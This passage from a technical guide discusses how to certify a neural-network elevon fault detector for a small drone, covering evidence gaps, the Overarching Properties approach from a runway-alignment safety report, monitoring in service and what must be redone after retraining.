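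| The installed detector matches the verified one | Comparison of every weight; rounding limit; tests on the flight computer | Compiler, settings and processor stay the same | Errors that the test inputs do not reveal |
| False alarms rarely cause loss of control | Complete alarm logic run on whole flights; joint errors of both detectors | Test flights include the worst permitted gusts | A gyro fault that misleads both detectors |
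| The drone can land after a correct alarm | Flights with the real detector triggering the backup controller | The detector names the correct elevon | Failures late in an approach |

A reviewer would probably start with the last row, because the Minnesota landings used no real detector. The team needs to fly the detector, the persistence rule and the controller together, starting at a safe height.

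Another objection is that the detector may mistake other failures for elevon faults. Its outputs cover only the two elevons, but a failing motor or a damaged wing also changes how the drone moves. If the network reports a motor failure as a stuck elevon, the drone may switch to a controller that relies on the throttle for speed and height. The team should test the detector with every plausible failure of other parts, and prevent the drone from changing controllers when the motor is not responding.

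The reviewer may also ask why the drone needs a network at all. The only convincing answer is to compare fault detection with and without the network on the same flights. If the residual and a test roll meet the requirement without the network, the applicant should remove it, which also removes most of the table. The propeller study suggests that a network is more likely to be worth using for identifying the failed part than for detecting a failure.

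The second row is the weakest point because the step from the sampled inputs to the whole operational design domain is statistical and depends on the simulator. The applicant should say so and claim credit from the proof only for the small disturbances it covers.

### Process-based assurance and Overarching Properties

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 builds confidence mainly from a series of development steps, each with its own evidence. The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis, called Overarching Properties, for software that existing standards do not suit. It asks whether the finished product has three properties:

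- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report does not represent FAA policy. Its authors, from GE, assumed assurance level A, which is above the draft standard's maximum.

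The design has three cameras, each with an input filter and a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. The flight management system announces a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues wrote a short argument for each property, and an applicant has to support every premise with evidence. They would check the model after training and again on the target computer or a suitable substitute. Conventional parts of the system could still follow DO-178C.

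Innocuity is the difficult property, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that its requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues instead require the team to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and to address each one in the network's requirements or in the equipment that uses its output. They acknowledge that proving such a list complete is hard. For the elevon detector, the list would include reporting a heavier camera as a weak elevon and reporting a motor fault as an elevon fault.

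The approach has the advantage of putting the product's behaviour first. A small company could offer a solver's proof as direct evidence without fitting it into a development step designed for large vision systems. The approach also exposes assumptions that a checklist may leave hidden. However, two reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and an applicant has few precedents to show them. The runway example is also only a plan for a safety case. It does not settle how to define an abnormal input, measure a network's failure probability or test whether complex data is representative. Three networks trained on the same data could also give the same wrong answer, which the ten-cycle rule would not detect.

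A process is easier to plan, price and audit. It also catches mistakes that tests on the product can miss, such as training the detector on a flight reserved for testing. But a team can complete every step and still build an oversensitive detector. A small manufacturer would do best to collect its evidence in the order of the draft standard, which reviewers are likely to know, and present it as an explicit argument like the one in the table above. Following the draft makes it harder to forget a piece of evidence, and the argument shows whether the evidence supports the claim.

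### Monitoring in service and retraining

The safety argument depends on assumptions that can stop being true after delivery. Paul and colleagues list sensor updates, recalibration and processor changes among the causes of unfamiliar inputs. On the elevon drone, servomotors also wear and operators change payloads. The drone should therefore log every alarm, rejected input and disagreement between the two detectors, as well as the network's scores throughout each flight.

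Before the first delivery, the team should set limits that trigger an investigation. Suppose the approval is based on a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In 2,000 fleet hours the team would expect two, and six or more would occur by chance only 1.7 per cent of the time, so six would be a reasonable point at which to restrict the detector's authority and look for a cause. Scores can give an earlier warning. If the margins on healthy flights shrink each month, the detector is moving towards false alarms even if none has occurred yet.

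Missed detections are harder to monitor because they leave no alarm in the log. Operators have to find them by inspecting elevons and servomotors at fixed intervals and comparing any damage with the recordings.

A retrained network is a new function, even if its shape and most of its training data stay the same. The team can keep the hazard assessment, the operational design domain, the sensor tolerances and the test programs, provided that nothing else on the drone has changed. It has to repeat the work that depends on the weights:

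- the detection and false alarm tests, with the complete alarm logic
- the stability proofs and the rounding limit
- the comparison between the trained and installed versions
- the count of joint errors with the independent detector

The team also needs new test flights if engineers used the old ones to improve the network. The team should list every fault that the old network caught and the new one misses, because a new version can score better overall and still stop detecting a kind of fault that it must catch for the safety argument to hold.

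The new network can first run silently on the fleet while the old one keeps control. This measures false alarms on real flights at little risk, but it will reveal few missed faults because real faults are rare. Changing only the threshold is simpler because the Lipschitz constant stays the same. However, every margin changes, so the team has to recalculate the radii and repeat the alarm tests.
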